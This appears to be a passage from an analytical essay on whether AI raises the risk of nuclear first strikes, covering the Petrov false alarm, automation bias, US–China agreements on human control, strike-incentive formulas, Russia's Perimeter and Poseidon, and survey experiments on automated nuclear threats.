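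The usual test case is a false alarm in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. He did not fully trust the system, which was new, and he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, but he correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

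Some made-up numbers show how much a second sensor can help. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack on a given day in a crisis. The satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of peaceful days. An alarm then has a 50 per cent chance of being real, the same as Petrov's estimate. Now suppose the radars are equally reliable and fail for unrelated reasons. After a satellite alarm, the chance of an attack falls to 1 per cent if the radars raise no alarm and rises to 99 per cent if they do. In Ellsberg's terms, waiting a few minutes for the radars can move the chance of an attack from well above a threshold of 0.25 to far below it.

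AI could make this check faster and add more sensors to it, so that a false alarm like Petrov's might never reach a watch officer. But the benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. If one AI system combines all the data and misreads it, the satellites and radars will seem to agree when they don't. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and that an enemy might hack or deceive it. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, Ariga (2026) similarly argues that each automated layer of missile warning in Korea speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another way in.

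The main objection is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Horowitz cites an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

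A future Petrov with such an aid might pass the alarm on. Scharre adds that an automated system in Petrov's place would have followed its programming. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models can account for the stakes and context, so one might well flag five missiles as a strange first strike. That's plausible, but a better system could also worsen automation bias, because people who have never seen it fail have little reason to doubt it. Training can help, and Horowitz thinks overconfidence is most likely while a technology is new. Later, people may trust it too little and ignore correct warnings.

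### Agreements to slow a crisis

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

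This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets an hour is nominally involved in each decision, but has little time to consider it. Compliance would also be hard to check. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and that a state could change the software minutes after an inspection. They suggest that weapons keep secure records of their operators' actions for investigators to examine later, which might deter cheating but wouldn't help during a crisis.

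Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The forum could not interrupt a clash that lasts 36 seconds, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when a government has to decide whether the other side's drone fired by mistake and people still have the chance to stop.

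Human control of nuclear launch prevents a machine from firing the weapons by itself, but it doesn't address the reasons a person might have for firing them. In the crisis between A and B, people make every decision, and A's leaders are tempted to strike because B's drones seem to be following A's launchers. Even if B promised that no computer would ever launch its missiles, its drones could still follow those launchers. To reduce the pressure to strike first, states would have to limit the conventional weapons or what they may attack. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would keep swarms apart and prohibit attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any state with such swarms would accept it, because the state would have to give up too much military capability.

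## Whether a state that fears for its forces would strike first

The third premise is that A's leaders will fire first if they come to believe that B could destroy their launchers by morning. Their belief may matter more than how good B's drones really are. Geist and Lohn write that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that works. A could give in or look for other weapons if its launchers were plainly obsolete, but if B's tracking only might work, A still has missiles to fire and can't tell how long it will keep them.

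Jean-Marc Rickli called strategy "highly psychological" in a chapter of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Vincent Boulanin. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues add in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) that AI is unusually easy to misjudge, because it can improve almost any weapon and nobody can count or photograph software. They argue that a rival's investment in AI could by itself lead a state to do something destabilizing.

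But the reactions they list are joining a race in AI, building more nuclear weapons, changing doctrine, raising alert levels and automating launch. The closest of these to a first strike is a change of doctrine, in which a state such as China or India drops its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Experts at SIPRI's workshops even doubted that worry about AI alone would make a state raise its alert level, unless its relations with its rivals were already getting much worse. So the case that a state would strike first just because it believes its forces are vulnerable is much weaker than the good case that this belief would alarm it.

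Uncertainty also affects B. Horowitz argues that so much could go wrong with an attack on hidden launchers that the attacker would probably hesitate. In the threshold model, A's decision depends on how likely B is to attack, not on how likely the attack is to succeed. If B privately thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, it will probably hold back, however alarming its drones look to A. A would therefore fire first only if it believed that B trusted its own drones.

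But A can't see B's doubts, and B may not have any. In a wargame by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), some teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack in one scenario.

### Why firing first may not help

If B can still retaliate, firing first brings on the destruction that A fears. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this objection as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. Striking first beats a safe peace only if

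V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D, the damage from retaliation, is 100 and I is 1 (both made-up values), a strike with a 95 per cent chance of success is worth making when V is more than about 6. At a 50 per cent chance, V has to exceed 102, and at 10 per cent it has to exceed 910, about nine times D. The chance of success, π, is close to zero against a rival with missile submarines at sea.

The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which A's leaders doubt, but the objection doesn't depend on that assumption. In the simplified version of Ellsberg's model, the threshold for striking first is twice as high when only the state's own forces are vulnerable as when both sides' forces are. The pressure should therefore be strongest between two states that could each disarm the other, and weaker for a small nuclear power facing a large one.

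A small power might still fire only a few weapons. A could destroy the airfields that B's drones fly from and keep its other missiles to deter a reply. This would be a huge gamble, because it would give B a strong reason to destroy A's remaining launchers immediately. SIPRI's workshop participants doubted that a state would launch a nuclear attack because an AI system predicted an enemy strike. Some found it more believable that a state such as North Korea would turn to nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness if it were losing a conventional war. Boulanin and colleagues give AI only a secondary role in that scenario, as one of several technologies that could make the conventional forces so unequal.

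### What else a frightened state can do

A real government can do more than strike or wait.

| Option | How it helps | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers | The enemy has more places to search | The enemy may think an attack is coming |
| Hide them and use decoys | The enemy can't trust its tracking | Orders may not reach hidden crews |
| Concede | The crisis may end | The enemy may demand more next time |
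| Build more weapons | More of them survive | It takes years, and rivals may build more too |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before they can be hit | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegate launch authority | Killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation | An officer could fire by mistake |
| Automate retaliation | It can work even if nobody is left to give the order | A fault or a hacker could set it off |

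A can lower the danger most by hiding its weapons, which protects them without threatening B's. Conceding is unattractive but may be more likely than firing. Geist and Lohn think a state that can track its enemy's launchers could win a crisis without fighting because the enemy would give way, but they think the crisis could also escalate to nuclear war.

Launching on warning, delegating launch authority and automating the launch all make retaliation more certain. They give A less reason to fire first and B less reason to attack, but they replace some of the risk of a deliberate strike with the risk of an accident. If A lets 20 commanders fire on their own authority, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so wrongly during the crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent.

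*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that every nuclear power will keep people in charge of launch decisions as AI speeds up crises, even though several countries have pledged to do so. It cites James Johnson's argument that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI built to assume that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

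### What nuclear-armed states have done

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Once switched on, the system checked whether a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil and whether it still had a link to the General Staff. If the link was lost, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a version that would have fired by itself, but seem to have rejected it.

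Boulanin and colleagues report that Perimeter was also meant to stop an overeager leader from launching too soon. Leaders who were sure their country would retaliate even if they died could wait to see whether a warning was real. So a government that had an enormous arsenal but feared losing its command chose partial automation as an alternative to firing early. The original system followed simple rules. Russian media say it still exists and now uses some kind of AI, but Boulanin and colleagues could not tell whether the reported upgrades involved AI.

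Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, depends more on AI. Russia revealed it in 2015 as Status-6 and is still developing it. Radio hardly works underwater, so the torpedo would have to cross an ocean and evade defences largely on its own. Geist and Lohn trace the project to Russian fears that American weapons could destroy most of Russia's missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest. At the 100 km/h they suggest, a 7,000 km voyage would take almost three days. That is too slow to beat an incoming attack, but Russia could still use the torpedo to retaliate.

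They also describe a shift in how Russia plans to use its missiles. Around 2000, Russia expected its mobile launchers to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles. It later grew worried about the launchers and invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Since Sarmat's silos would probably not survive an attack, Russia would have to launch the missiles while the attack was under way. That could push its leaders to fire first in a crisis. Russia's worries were about American targeting as a whole, though AI may have added to them.

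In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that China has about 600 warheads and is on course for around 1,500 by 2035. According to Boulanin and colleagues, China is responding to American missile defence as well as fearing American AI and conventional weapons. More warheads would be a sensible answer to any of these threats, so the build-up can't show which matters most.

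In *Should AI stay or should AI go?* (2024), an article on first-strike incentives, Benjamin Zala argues that the risks of AI in nuclear command can be understood only alongside other non-nuclear technologies that threaten nuclear forces. On this view, much of the pressure to strike first would remain even if states removed AI from their command systems, and some uses of AI might reduce that pressure.

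### Confidence and risky uses of AI

Horowitz examines the reverse effect, how fear affects a state's use of AI. He argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. The United States, for example, decided against flying its B-21 bomber without a crew on nuclear missions, while Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Autocrats may also want automation if they doubt that their soldiers would obey a launch order.

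If Horowitz is right that states with less confidence in their nuclear arsenals are likelier to automate, the danger could reinforce itself. Better sensors would most weaken confidence in small arsenals, so their owners would be the likeliest to automate. But Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, so confidence must depend on more than the number of weapons. Horowitz points to Russia's weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Anyone who judges a state's confidence by its use of AI will always find that the two match, so a fair test would have to measure confidence beforehand.

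He expects the danger to change as armed forces get used to a technology:

1. **Overconfidence.** People trust the technology more than it deserves. An attacker, for example, may believe that its software has found every launcher.
2. **Too little trust.** Expectations fall, sometimes after accidents, while the technology keeps improving. Horowitz's historical example is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones.
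3. **Calibration.** With experience, people learn roughly how far to trust it.

Experts at RAND's workshops also thought the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible. Armed forces may find it hard to learn how far to trust AI in nuclear matters, because nobody can practise on real nuclear attacks. Horowitz suggests that faster progress could help by making systems reliable sooner. It could also lead armed forces to replace each system before they have learned its faults.

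### Automating a threat to get one's way

A state might also automate its launch decision to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether this would work. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the explicit threat, he would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public saw one version, while members of parliament (MPs) saw both.

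| Compared with an explicit threat that Putin would carry out | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The MPs, however, did not find them more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer would decide. They may have backed down because they were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or because they thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily. In the 2023 study, automation also raised the public's estimate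 of the chance of accidental nuclear use by 13 points, but it did not raise the MPs' estimate.

Nobody in the scenario was about to lose their nuclear weapons, so the experiments don't test the third premise. They do suggest that a state could have a reason to automate even if it felt safe. If it did automate, the system might still be running when a real crisis came.

### What the historical record shows

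In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars among all wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that leaders avoid attacking first partly because doing so would hurt them politically. In October 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had several hours' warning of an Egyptian and Syrian attack but decided against striking first because she wanted American support.

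This is good evidence that fear of attack rarely starts a war by itself. It is weaker evidence about a disarming nuclear strike, because none of the threatened states in Reiter's three cases faced the loss of a nuclear arsenal. The lack of any nuclear first strike since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 doesn't prove much either, because a 1 per cent risk every year would still have left a 46 per cent chance of no such strike in those 77 years.

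The Chinese–Soviet crisis of 1969, described in Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), is closer to the situation of A and B. After deadly border clashes, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's small nuclear force. Chinese leaders left Beijing, put their forces on alert and agreed to talks. They took several of the options in the table and did not fire. But China had very few weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, so firing first would have achieved little.

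On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled nearby in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, yet Russia responded only with conventional ones. However, the attack did not threaten Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, and it was over before Russia's leaders had to decide whether to use the bombers or lose them. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons for a follow-up attack.

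India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. On the last day India hit Nur Khan airbase, which is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Both countries agreed to a ceasefire within hours. Their restraint is encouraging, because the strike could easily have looked like the start of a larger attack. But India is not known to have hunted Pakistan's nuclear launchers, and the fighting ended before either side had spent days wondering whether its arsenal would survive.

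### Acting early against a rival's lead in AI

A's leaders fear an attack tonight. A state that watches a rival pull ahead in AI may instead have a reason to strike because it expects to be helpless in ten years, even if it sees no sign of an attack. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib made this kind of preventive argument in 2025. It applies even if the rival is planning nothing, as long as the rival can't convincingly promise not to exploit its lead later, when nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

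Events that would calm A's leaders might therefore not reassure a state that is falling behind. A's leaders would relax if B's drones turned back, or if better sensors showed that no attack was coming. In the preventive case, a peaceful year brings no relief if the gap has grown. But while A has only until morning to act, the state that is falling behind has months or years to negotiate, spy, catch up or protect its forces.

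*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of retaliation, which restrains nuclear-armed states, has no equivalent in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, so waiting would not make the loser any safer. But the loser would still have working nuclear weapons after its rival built AGI. The rival would have to find and destroy them, which could take years if it first had to build the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario.

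A nuclear strike would be a terrible way to stop the leading state's AI programme, because that state can already retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. Sabotage or a cyberattack on its data centres would be less likely to end in immediate destruction. But the leading state might respond by bombing bases that also serve its rival's nuclear forces. The rival's leaders would then face the same choice as A's leaders, with as little time to decide.
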